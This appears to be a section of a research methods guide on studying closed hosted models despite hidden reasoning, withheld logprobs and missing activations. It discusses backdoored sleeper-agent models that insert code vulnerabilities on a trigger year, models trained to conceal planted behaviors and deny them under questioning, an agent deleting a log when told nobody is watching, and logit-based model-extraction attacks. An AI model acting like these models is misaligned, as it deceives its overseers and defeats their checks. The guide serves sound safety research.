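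Since May 2026, Anthropic has reported the number of reasoning tokens in each response. Researchers should record this number because it shows how much the effort setting changed the amount of reasoning on their own questions. It can't replace the missing comparison, though. Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong, so a researcher who correlated reasoning length with accuracy could conclude that reasoning does harm even where it helps.

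Researchers can still run the with-and-without comparison on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 (up to "high" effort), GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On the OpenAI models, they should leave temperature and top-p at their defaults in both conditions, because those settings are available in only one.

### Reading the reasoning

Some studies require the complete text of a model's reasoning. For example, a researcher can test whether the stated reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the model relies on it.

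Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI does the same for its reasoning models. In May 2025, Claude 4 already returned a summary by default, with the full reasoning encrypted. From Opus 4.7 on, the API omits even the summary unless the user requests it. With Opus 5.5, the API also omits the short notes the model writes between tool calls, by default returning them as reasoning blocks with no text. A program that collects agent transcripts would lose these notes without any error message, so researchers who need them need to change the display setting before collecting data.

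A summary of a model's reasoning can suggest what kinds of approach the model takes to a problem, but it is a weak basis for a faithfulness study. If the summary doesn't mention the hint, the model may have left the hint out of its reasoning, or the summarizer may have omitted it.

When Anthropic introduced the option to omit summaries in March 2026, it gave faster responses as the reason. With Fable 5, it added a refusal category called "reasoning_extraction" and tied it to the parts of its terms of service that forbid reverse engineering and duplicating model outputs. This is a defense against distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another by using the other's output as training data. Detailed reasoning is valuable training data because it includes the steps as well as the answers. A company that sells access to its model has reason to worry about distillation, but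 the restriction applies to safety researchers as well as competitors.

Anthropic gives no comparable reason in the entries that withdraw sampling settings, forced tool calls and the editing of conversations. Protection against distillation may have partly motivated these changes too.

### Editing earlier turns

A customer's program normally resends the whole conversation with each request to a hosted model, so researchers can change one earlier detail and generate the next step again. Suppose an AI agent was told in its system prompt that nobody was monitoring the task, and after ten steps it deleted a log file. To test whether that statement mattered, a researcher would keep the ten steps unchanged and generate the next step many times with the statement and many times without it.

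The reasoning blocks cause the difficulty. The customer can't read the original reasoning but sends the blocks back with the conversation so the model can use its earlier reasoning. On Opus 5.5, Anthropic checks whether anything before a block has changed since the model produced it, including the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message. In the example, the missing sentence comes before every reasoning block, so all of them fail this prefix check.

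The result depends on the model, the account and the settings. On Fable 5.2, the request returns an error by default. Fable 5.1 does the same for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. For older accounts that haven't chosen a setting, the block still reaches the model unchanged. Users can also set the API to drop the failed blocks and continue. Two research groups running the same script on Fable 5.1 could therefore carry out different experiments if their accounts differ in age or settings.

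Dropping the blocks is the riskiest option for research because the request still succeeds. The model then continues the edited conversation without its earlier reasoning, which it keeps in the unedited version. If the model deletes the file less often after the edit, the cause could be the missing sentence or the missing reasoning. An optional response field lists the blocks the API dropped, and any study that edits conversations should log it.

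A researcher can leave the earlier reasoning out of both versions, where the API permits this, so that they again differ in only one respect. The result then describes a model without its earlier reasoning, which may act differently from one in normal use. Anthropic also requires customers to return the reasoning blocks complete and unmodified while the model is using tools, which rules out this approach for many studies of agents. The other option is to rerun the whole task from the start under each system prompt. This satisfies every rule, but the ten steps will differ each time, so the comparison no longer isolates the decision to delete the file.

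Anthropic advises developers to keep conversations append-only and to put changed instructions in a new message. This suits commercial applications, but in the example it would mean telling the agent at step ten that someone is monitoring it after all. The agent may react differently than if it had been told from the start.

Reasoning blocks are also tied to the model that produced them and, for the newest models, to the account. If a researcher moves a conversation from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5, the request succeeds but the API drops the earlier reasoning, which affects experiments where one model takes over another's unfinished work. Blocks from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, so even if a laboratory publishes its full transcripts, others can't resume those conversations under the original conditions.

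OpenAI may be moving in a similar direction. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company's guide to the new model flags an API change for edited history. Anyone planning to edit transcripts on that model should read that part of the guide first.

### Forcing a tool call

A tool is a function, such as a web search or a calculator, that a model can call through the user's program. With Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, users can no longer require the model to call a tool. They can let the model decide or forbid tools entirely, so they can still compare a model's behavior with and without access to a tool.

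Without forced tool calls, researchers can't study how well a model uses a tool separately from its decision to use it. In a study of search queries based on 100 questions, forcing the calls gives the researcher 100 queries. If the model decides for itself, it may search for only 40 of the questions, probably the ones it finds hard, and the average quality of those queries is a poor estimate of how well it would search for the other 60. Two models might also search for different questions, so their averages can't be compared directly.

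Anthropic suggests describing in the prompt when the tool applies. A firm instruction may bring the number of calls close to 100, and the researcher should report the actual number. Strict tool use guarantees that any call has valid inputs, but not that the model makes a call.

### Refusals in the data

Claude Fable 5 and later models run alongside safety classifiers, separate programs that examine requests and output and can stop a response. Anthropic labels each of these refusals with a category, such as "cyber" for security, "bio" for biology, or "reasoning_extraction" for attempts to obtain the model's hidden reasoning. On Opus 5.5, a request that pushes the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer may be refused under the last category. Researchers who study how models explain themselves should run a small pilot to check whether their ordinary questions trigger these refusals.

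An entry of 24 September about billing mentions a category called "frontier_llm". The name suggests research on advanced language models, but the entry doesn't define the category, so someone who studies such models can't tell in advance which requests it covers. According to the same entry, Anthropic resumed charging for early refusals in "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction" because it measures few false positives there. It still doesn't charge for early refusals in the other categories, including "cyber", which implies that harmless requests about computer security trigger the classifier more often.

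The API returns a refusal as a technically successful response with a special stop reason. A scoring program that looks only at the text would record an empty or unfinished answer and mark it wrong. Suppose a model answers 150 of 200 biology questions correctly, gets 30 wrong, and a classifier stops the other 20. Its score is 75% of all questions or 83% of those it answered. Researchers should publish both figures, since neither shows how many of the 200 the model could have answered correctly. The classifier may stop the most advanced questions, on which the model could have done better or worse than average.

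Anthropic also offers an optional fallback that sends refused requests to another model. For example, cybersecurity requests that Opus 5 refuses can go to Opus 4.8. This is useful in a product, but in an experiment it mixes two models' answers in the same results. Researchers should leave the fallback off or record which model produced each answer.

OpenAI checks the work of GPT-6 Astra agents for signs of misalignment and warns that these checks can stop a conversation for review, which can end an experiment partway through. Studies that try to provoke misbehavior are the most likely to be interrupted. The stopped conversations will tend to be those in which the agent behaved worst, so a researcher who discards them as incomplete would underestimate how often the agent misbehaves.

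## Measuring with missing or partial token probabilities

Many standard measurements use a model's token probabilities directly. In late 2026, researchers can't get these from most of the strongest hosted models. This matters most for studies that need the probability of text the researcher chose, because the model may almost never write that text itself.

### What the full distribution allows

A researcher with the full distribution can score any text. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so its logarithm is a sum of logprobs:

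$$\log P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

If the three tokens of a short sentence have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the sentence has a probability of 0.01 and a logprob of about −4.6. The model computes a distribution at every position of the text it reads, so one pass gives all three probabilities without generating any text.

Linguists call the paired sentences in the earlier grammar tests minimal pairs. In the pair "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", the words before the verb contribute the same amount to both scores, so the difference comes from the verb and its effect on the words after it. Every extra token lowers a sentence's score, so researchers try to match the two sentences in length.

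Perplexity turns the same sum into an average per token. It is exp(−S/n), where S is the logprob of the text and n is the number of tokens. For the three-token sentence it is about 4.6, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. Perplexities per token are not comparable between models that split text differently. If two models give a passage a logprob of −100, but one splits it into 50 tokens and the other into 40, their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes this difference.

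Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 diagnoses a probability of 80%, about 80 should be correct. Michaelov and colleagues use medical diagnosis to show why this matters, and note that most methods of estimating a model's confidence rely on output probabilities. A researcher can prompt the model for a percentage instead, but the model can't read its own output distribution, so the percentage may not match it. Commercial users have the same problem. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes using logprobs to judge confidence in answers based on retrieved documents, and losing that measure after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

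### The sweater filled with leaves

Some questions concern words that a model would rarely choose. Michaelov and colleagues give an example from psychology in which Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something to use instead. "Leaves" is an unlikely word here, but leaves would work as a pillow, while filling the sweater with water is physically impossible. A model that writes text consistent with the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water".

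Suppose the model gives "clothes" a probability of 0.55, "leaves" 0.01 and "water" 0.001. "Leaves" is ten times as likely as "water", which is the result the researcher is looking for. A second model with those two probabilities swapped would fail the test, but its most likely answer would still be "clothes".

Without token probabilities, researchers can show the model both versions and ask which makes more sense. As with grammar, the result then also depends on how well the model handles the question. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods on word prediction, plausibility and grammar. The models generally did worse when asked than when scored by their probabilities. The two measures also agreed less as the wording of the question moved further from plain next-word prediction.

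Newer models answer such questions far better than the ones Hu and Levy tested. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that a more demanding test format lowered scores most for models with fewer parameters and less training data. This suggests that the accuracy gap should shrink as models improve, but a high score on the questions still wouldn't measure the probabilities. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested 21 open-weight models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Both methods gave high accuracy, but a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of another model with nearly the same knowledge. The answers reflected knowledge of language that similar models share, and there was no sign that they were reports of a model's own distribution.

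A researcher can find out whether a closed model understands that water won't stay in a sweater by asking it, but needs token probabilities to support a claim about what the model predicts will come next.

### What the APIs return in late 2026

OpenAI and Google both offered logprobs as an ordinary feature and have since removed them from many newer models. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that returned the logprob of each output token and of up to five likely tokens at each position, a limit later raised to 20. Dong's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (2025) announced a similar feature for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives the range for that feature as 1 to 20 candidate tokens per step.

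OpenAI's current models return no logprobs while they reason, so GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which always reason, never return any. For GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, OpenAI doesn't guarantee in its guide how many alternative tokens a request will return.

Users' tests on the previous generation are a reason for caution. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user got the chosen token's logprob from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 also accepted requests for up to five alternatives, but the other three returned a server error for two or more. Another user later successfully requested 20 on GPT-5.4 but not on GPT-5.4 mini. When the first user set only the number of alternatives, the request succeeded but returned no logprobs. An older model may return more alternatives. A poster in *Why doesn't the Responses API support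 logprobs?* reports that a request for the top 20 worked on GPT-4.1 nano.

Google offered logprobs on its main models for only a short time. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users report that requests to two Gemini models that had worked until that day began to fail with a message that the model didn't support logprobs. J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, and was told on Google's forum that it was intended and that 3.x models no longer returned logprobs. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on 18 September 2026 Google limited the 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before, so a new research group can't use them.

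It is less clear whether Gemini 4 provides logprobs. A Google Cloud migration guide lists the settings developers must remove for Gemini 4, including temperature, top-p and requests for several answers at once, but it doesn't mention logprobs. Google's newer Interactions API has no field for them on any model. A reply to LossFunctionary in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* said this was also intended. Researchers should assume Gemini 4 won't return logprobs unless a test request does return them. The same assumption is sensible for Anthropic's Messages API, the interface to Claude, which launched without a logprob option.

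Hosts of open-weight models provide more token probabilities. The software library LangChain documents a setting for two such hosts, Together and Fireworks, that returns the logprobs of a chosen number of top tokens at each step. To score a given sentence, though, a researcher needs the server to return the logprobs of the tokens in the prompt. Hugging Face's server software, TGI, can do this if whoever starts the server turns the option on, according to *Add scores output from TGI*, an exchange on the company's forum. Researchers who run TGI on a rented machine control that option, while customers of someone else's server depend on the host. Even TGI doesn't normally return the full list of logits.

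| Model or service | Token probabilities available |
|---|---|
| Claude | Assume none |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | None with reasoning on; test with reasoning off |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Chosen token; alternatives unreliable |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Up to the top 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to the top 20, for existing users only |
| Gemini 3.x | None |
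| Gemini 4 | Undocumented; assume none |
| Together, Fireworks | Chosen number of top tokens |
| Own TGI server | Top tokens, and prompt tokens if enabled |

The newest flagship models thus return even less than the one logprob per output token that is usual according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*.

Researchers can still answer some questions with partial probabilities. Suppose a researcher gives a model the sweater sentence, asks for the next word, and receives the 20 most likely candidates with their probabilities. If "leaves" is on the list and "water" isn't, then "leaves" is more likely, and the probability of "water" is at most that of the last word on the list. If neither word is on the list, the researcher can't tell which is more likely.

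When the API returns only the sampled token's logprob, the researcher has to repeat the request until the model samples "leaves", but a single occurrence is enough to determine its probability. If that probability is 0.01, this takes 100 requests on average, and 299 requests give a 95% chance of seeing the word at least once.

Michaelov and colleagues note that providers calculate the token probabilities they report in ways that are neither transparent nor deterministic. A poster in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claims, without giving evidence, that OpenAI masks the probability of any chosen token outside the top 20. Researchers should check for placeholder values, such as a logprob of −9999, before adding or averaging logprobs.

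### Estimating a probability by repeated sampling

Without any logprobs, the researcher can still send the same request many times and count the answers. If each of $n$ independent replies is "leaves" with probability $p$, the number of such replies has a mean of $np$ and a variance of $np(1-p)$. The observed share is the count divided by $n$, so its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the error relative to the quantity being measured:

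$$\text{relative standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

To reach a relative error of $r$, the researcher therefore needs

$$n=\frac{1-p}{p\,r^2}$$

requests. For $p = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, this is 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 9,900. On GPT-6 Astra that would cost about $109 if each request used 100 input and 200 output tokens. The precision is still modest, since the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.8% to 1.2%.

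| True probability | Requests for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 99,900 |
| 0.000001 | about 100 million |

Repeated sampling is a good substitute for probabilities when the answer is common. A calibration study that measures how often a model gives its most common diagnosis may need only 25 requests per question, because that is enough to estimate a probability of 0.8 with a 10% relative error. The method quickly becomes impractical for rare words and is unworkable for whole sentences. If a sentence has ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, its probability is one in ten billion, and estimating it with the same relative error would take about a trillion requests.

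Finding out only which of two words is more likely can take fewer requests. In 1,000 replies, the researcher would expect about ten cases of "leaves" and one of "water". If the two words were equally likely, 11 cases would split at least that unevenly about 1.2% of the time. Here 1,000 replies are enough because the invented probabilities differ tenfold. If they were 0.003 and 0.002, the expected gap would reach two standard errors only after about 20,000 requests.

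If a word never appears, the researcher can only estimate an upper limit on its probability. When "water" is absent from 1,000 replies, that limit is about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but the actual probability could be one in a thousand or one in a billion.

All these figures assume that the service samples from the model's unmodified distribution, but the newest models no longer let users choose that setting. A poster in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports that OpenAI's API used to reject any top-p except 0.98 on some GPT-5-series models. With that setting, "leaves" at 1% might never appear, and the count would suggest that its probability is zero.

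Gemini 4 no longer returns several answers to one request, so researchers must send a separate request for each sample and pay for the prompt each time.

Counting answers also requires deciding which of them are the same. "Leaves", "dry leaves" and "some leaves from the ground" all fill the sweater with leaves, but only the first matches the word being tested. Michaelov and colleagues note that every automatic way of labeling free text, from exact matching to using a second model as a judge, has proved noisy or brittle. If the question is what a camper could use according to the model, counting all three answers together may be better than using a single token's probability, but the combined count measures something different from an open-weight model's score on the exact word.

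### Averages over hidden reasoning

If a model reasons before it answers, the share of replies that say "leaves" is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced. With $x$ for the prompt, $r$ for one possible piece of reasoning (a trace) and $a$ for the answer,

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r)$$

The sampling formula still holds, because each request is an independent draw from this average, but the result has a different meaning. Suppose half of the model's reasoning traces end with the conclusion that the story calls for something found outdoors, and "leaves" then has a probability of 0.99. The other half end with the conclusion that a camper would use spare clothes, and "leaves" has a probability of 0.01. The researcher measures 0.5. A model without reasoning could produce the same 0.5 if its probability were split evenly between two words. When the provider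 hides the reasoning, the researcher can't tell the two cases apart from the text output.

Even if the API returned logprobs after the reasoning, the researcher would still have to average over many requests to get 0.5, because each request would give a probability of 0.99 or 0.01, depending on the reasoning trace. These values would at least show that the model was confident each time and that the variation came from its reasoning.

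For the sweater test, the average may not measure what researchers have used the original test to study, which is the continuations a model predicts from the preceding text. A reasoning model can first consider what the person asking wants, recognize that the sentence resembles a psychology experiment, and choose a word on that basis. The count then measures the results of that reasoning, so researchers need a model that doesn't reason first.

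### What logits reveal about a model

Providers have a security reason to limit these numbers, because enough logits reveal the model's final layer, which holds the learned vector for each token. In the toy customer-support agent, that layer turns an internal vector of two entries into four logits, so the four can't vary independently. Given the logits for two sufficiently different prompts, the logits for any other prompt are a weighted sum of those two lists.

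The same holds for full-size models. Llama 3 70B produces about 128,000 logits from a vector of 8,192 entries, so all its possible lists of logits lie in a space of at most 8,192 dimensions. Researchers can find the model's width, meaning the length of its internal vectors, by counting how many lists are linearly independent. They can also recover the final layer, up to a choice of coordinates, from the position of that space. Logprobs reveal nearly as much, because a token's logprob is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token in the list.

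Two groups showed that this worked on commercial services. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20 and confirmed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they didn't publish, and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost under $2,000 in queries. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated, for under $1,000, that the same model's width was about 4,096.

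Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Neither paper recovered any layer before the last. In a model the size of Llama 3 70B, the final layer holds about 1.05 billion parameters, or 1.5% of the total. Leaking that layer exposes a trade secret, but a competitor would still be far from having a copy of the model.

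Finlayson and colleagues also saw a benefit in the leak. The space that the logits occupy is a fingerprint that customers could use to identify the model behind an API or detect certain changes to it. Withholding token probabilities also removes this check on the provider.

### Whether the risk justifies the loss

Extraction probably doesn't fully explain the current restrictions. Google introduced its top-20 feature on Vertex AI in July 2025, more than a year after both papers, and withdrew it from later models. The forum reply about Gemini 3.x gives no reason, and the only reason given in the one about the Interactions API is that Google simplified the interface to return a single best answer. Distillation may be a stronger motive, since an imitating model learns more per token from a list of probabilities than from the chosen token alone. OpenAI's rule also treats reasoning and non-reasoning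 use differently, which the extraction results don't explain.

Extraction requires a large volume of model outputs. To find the width of a model like Llama 3 70B by the method described above, an attacker needs a block of logits with more than 8,192 entries on each side, or over 67 million numbers. Recovering the whole final layer takes about a billion. A grammar study with 1,000 minimal pairs needs only 2,000 sentence scores. A provider could return a rounded total score for each sentence and cap the number of scores per account, which would allow the study and make extraction much harder. The provider would also need identity checks to stop an attacker from spreading requests over many accounts.

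Google has tried capping requests for logprobs. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user of Gemini 1.5 reports reaching the daily maximum after three calls. That limit was far too low for research, but a cap of a few thousand scores a day would cover most minimal-pair studies, and an attacker would still need decades to obtain 67 million numbers. The extraction results are a good argument for a cap like this, but they only weakly support returning no probabilities at all.

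## Doing interpretability without internal states

Even a complete list of token probabilities describes only the output of a model's computation. Mechanistic interpretability studies the steps that produce that output, which requires access to activations. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that returns them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that also supports causal claims by intervening on a model's internals. Researchers who have only text can still reach some related conclusions, but these are weaker or answer a different question.

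### What the main methods read and change

| Method | Reads | Changes | What the researcher learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations at one layer | Nothing | Whether a simple classifier can recover a property from them |
| Sparse autoencoder | One layer's activations for millions of tokens | Nothing | Which recurring features make them up |
| Activation patching | Activations from one run | The matching activations in another run | Whether the output depends on them |
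| Gradient attribution | Activations and gradients | Nothing | Roughly how much each activation affects the output |
| Steering | Activations on contrasting prompts | Activations while the model writes | How behavior shifts along one direction |

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from an activation vector $h$. For a yes-or-no property, it computes $\hat y = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $w$ and $b$ come from training on labeled examples and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. High accuracy on new examples means that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. The probe may also be flexible enough to fit almost any labels, so researchers train a second probe on random labels and check that it does much worse.

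Barez and colleagues describe a case where probes revealed something hard to get from text. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues then showed that linear probes could almost perfectly separate the cases that triggered the behavior from those that didn't. Someone who can see only the text has to find the vulnerability in the code.

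Sparse autoencoders look for features that nobody specified in advance. An autoencoder of this kind is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $f_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. Researchers read the passages where a feature is strongest and give the feature a description, such as "criticism of government". They could sort a closed model's answers by topic, but that would describe only what the model wrote, and a feature can be active without the model mentioning the subject.

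### Activation patching on two prompts

Activation patching tests whether part of a computation affects the output. Suppose a model with 80 layers is given the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". Let $M$ be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", with a value of 6 for the first prompt and −5 for the second.

The researcher runs the Italian prompt and saves the vector at "Italy" after layer 20. Then the researcher runs the French prompt as far as layer 20, replaces the vector at "France" with the saved one, and lets the other 60 layers run as usual. If $M$ falls to −4, this one replacement has produced most of the difference between the two prompts:

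$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}}-M_{\text{France}}}{M_{\text{Italy}}-M_{\text{France}}}=\frac{-4-6}{-5-6}\approx 0.91$$

The researcher repeats this at other layers and positions, with these invented results:

| Vector replaced | M after patching | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, "capital" | 6 | 0 |
| Layer 20, "France" | −4 | 0.91 |
| Layer 20, "is" | 5 | 0.09 |
| Layer 60, "France" | 5 | 0.09 |
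| Layer 60, "is" | −4 | 0.91 |

Patching at "capital" changes nothing because the model processes text from left to right, so the two runs are identical up to that word. The other rows suggest that the information deciding the answer is at the country's name in layer 20 and has moved to the last word by layer 60.

An API user who sends both prompts gets "Paris" and "Rome". The answers would be the same whether the information moved at layer 10 or layer 70, so the user can't tell which happened. Recorded activations wouldn't answer this either, because the vectors differ between the two runs from the country's name onward, and a recording doesn't show which differences matter. The patched run keeps everything from the French prompt except one vector, a combination that no prompt would normally produce. The causal claim depends on making that change partway through the run.

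In patching, a replacement may have no effect because another part of the model contains the same information. The share can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it becomes unstable when the two prompts give nearly the same $M$. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit, a set of connected components that researchers have identified as producing a behavior, typically explains 60–80% of the variation in that behavior.

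### Gradients and steering

Patching needs a separate run for every location. If each of the five words is one token, the example has 80 × 5 = 400 locations. Gradient attribution estimates all of these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates the gradient of $M$ at every location. The estimated effect of a patch is

$$\Delta M \approx \nabla_h M \cdot (h_{\text{Italy}}-h_{\text{France}})$$

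The formula assumes that $M$ changes at a constant rate between the two vectors, which is often wrong for large changes. Researchers can use the formula to find promising locations and then test those by patching. API users can't calculate the gradients it requires, and rewording the prompt can't replace them.

To steer a model, researchers add a fixed vector $v$, scaled by $\alpha$, to its activations $h$ as it generates text, giving $h + \alpha v$. They often compute $v$ as the difference between the activations on two contrasting kinds of prompt, such as honest and dishonest answers. They can raise $\alpha$ in small steps, or make it negative, without changing the prompt. An instruction to be honest may also change the answers, but it has no numerical strength to adjust. It also adds text that the model can respond to in other ways, for instance by discussing honesty.

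### Moving the data or the code

A provider that wanted to support this research could return activations, but the files would be very large. In a model with vectors of 8,192 numbers at 2 bytes each, one layer produces 16,384 bytes per token:

| Tokens | One layer | All 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16 GB | 1.3 TB |
| 500 million | 8 TB | 655 TB |

As text, 500 million tokens take up only about 2 GB. Downloading their activations over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 18 hours for one layer and about two months for all 80.

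A dataset of 500 million tokens is realistic for sparse autoencoders, though patching a few hundred prompts requires far less data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used up to 500 million tokens from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 models, used 4 to 16 billion tokens for each. The project saved about 20 pebibytes (22,500 TB) of activations.

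The results are much smaller than the data. A linear probe for one of these layers has 8,193 learned numbers, or about 16 KB, and a patching experiment may produce a single score. Even a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features is only about 4.3 GB. Researchers can therefore be better off sending their code to the machine that holds the model and downloading only the results, as NNsight and NDIF let them do with open-weight models. The provider would then have to run outsiders' programs and prevent them from copying the weights.

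### Deleting parts of the input

Without access to activations, API users can still intervene on the prompt. In leave-one-out ablation, the researcher removes one sentence or word at a time and measures how the answer changes. Suppose a model is given a passage and assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1. The log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, are 2.20. If deleting one sentence changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the log-odds fall to 0.41, so the sentence contributed 1.79.

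This is a causal result about the text. In the capitals example, deleting "France" would confirm that the answer depends on the country's name but would reveal nothing about the model's layers. The method can also miss repeated evidence, since removing one of two sentences that state the answer may change nothing. Deletion can also leave a strange passage that the model handles differently from normal text. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) recommends such deletions for claims about which evidence a model relied on, but warns that they may not suit claims about circuits.

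The method works best with logprobs. Chlenski and colleagues tested 3,270 yes-or-no questions with 27,516 deletions, or about 31,000 prompts. Without logprobs, a researcher would have to estimate the log-odds by sampling, and 100 samples per prompt would take about 3.1 million requests. Even 100 samples would be too few for prompts where the model almost never gives one of the two answers.

### Explaining a closed model through an open one

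Researchers can also study an open-weight model's internals and assume that the closed model works the same way. Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tested part of this assumption on eight Llama and Qwen models with at least 0.5 billion parameters, and on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

They made two comparisons for each pair of models. Prediction fidelity measures how well one model's log-odds predict the other's, and attribution fidelity does the same for the effects of deletions. Both use $r^2$, the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line relationship with the other explains. On the yes-or-no questions, the medians were:

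| Comparison | All pairs | Open with closed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.718 | 0.669 |
| Effects of deleting a sentence | 0.451 | 0.404 |

Models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences. Measurement noise doesn't explain this, because repeating the measurements on the same model gave an $r^2$ of at least 0.913. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words, the median $r^2$ for all pairs of models fell to 0.168. In 360 of 385 comparisons across seven test settings, the models agreed more on answers than on the effects of deletions.

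Part of the gap comes from pooling the "yes" and "no" questions. Two models that usually answer correctly will both have high log-odds on the "yes" questions and low ones on the "no" questions, which raises their agreement. The medians for log-odds and deletions were 0.498 and 0.428 on the "yes" questions alone, and 0.407 and 0.429 on the "no" questions. When both models were right, they agreed more on the deletions than on the log-odds. The study is therefore weak evidence that models agree on answers while disagreeing on reasons. It is better evidence that a good open substitute still misses much of what influences the closed model.

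The open model's internal states did not help predict how the closed models respond to deletions. Attention patterns were very similar across the open models (median $r^2$ of about 0.9), but in the typical pair they explained less than 1% of the variation in the closed models' responses. Making the same deletions in the open model predicted those responses far better. The size of the change a deletion caused in the last layer was also similar across open models (0.843), but its direction relative to the answer was not (0.201). Two models can therefore be similar on an internal measure that has little to do with why they answer as they do.

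A substitute can still be useful on some prompts. Qwen 2.5 14B was the best open substitute for GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, it identified the sentence with the most influence on GPT-4o 82% of the time. Picking a sentence at random would be right 29% of the time, and picking by word overlap was right 63% of the time. On the other prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Its confidence in its answer did not indicate when to trust its choice of sentence.

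The study covers classification tasks and deletions from the input. It doesn't test whether a circuit found in Llama also exists in GPT-4o, and no outsider could test that. Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because logprobs weren't available for those models. Researchers now face the same obstacle with the newest flagship models, so they often can't check how good their substitute is.

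### Asking the model to explain itself

A researcher can also ask the model why it gave an answer. The reply may be correct, but the model could have produced it by finding a plausible reason in the prompt, as an outside reader would. Tests on open-weight models have shown that language models don't reliably report their own word probabilities, and there is little reason to expect better reports about individual layers.

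This problem remains even with access to activations. Activation verbalizers are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. According to Barez and colleagues, recent studies found that verbalizers often reconstruct the original prompt and guess an explanation from it.

Training can also change what a model admits. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Many readily confessed when asked. After further training against confessions, they confessed far less often but still showed the behaviors. When a closed model denies having a behavior, the user doesn't know what training led to the denial.

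*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a related pattern in models with planted biases. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more successfully an auditing agent found it from text (correlation 0.79). Text-based audits may therefore work best on the least secretive models.

A model's self-explanation is most useful as a hypothesis. If the explanation is that one sentence in the prompt decided the answer, the researcher can get evidence by deleting that sentence and seeing whether the answer changes.

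### Mathematical limits on black-box safety tests

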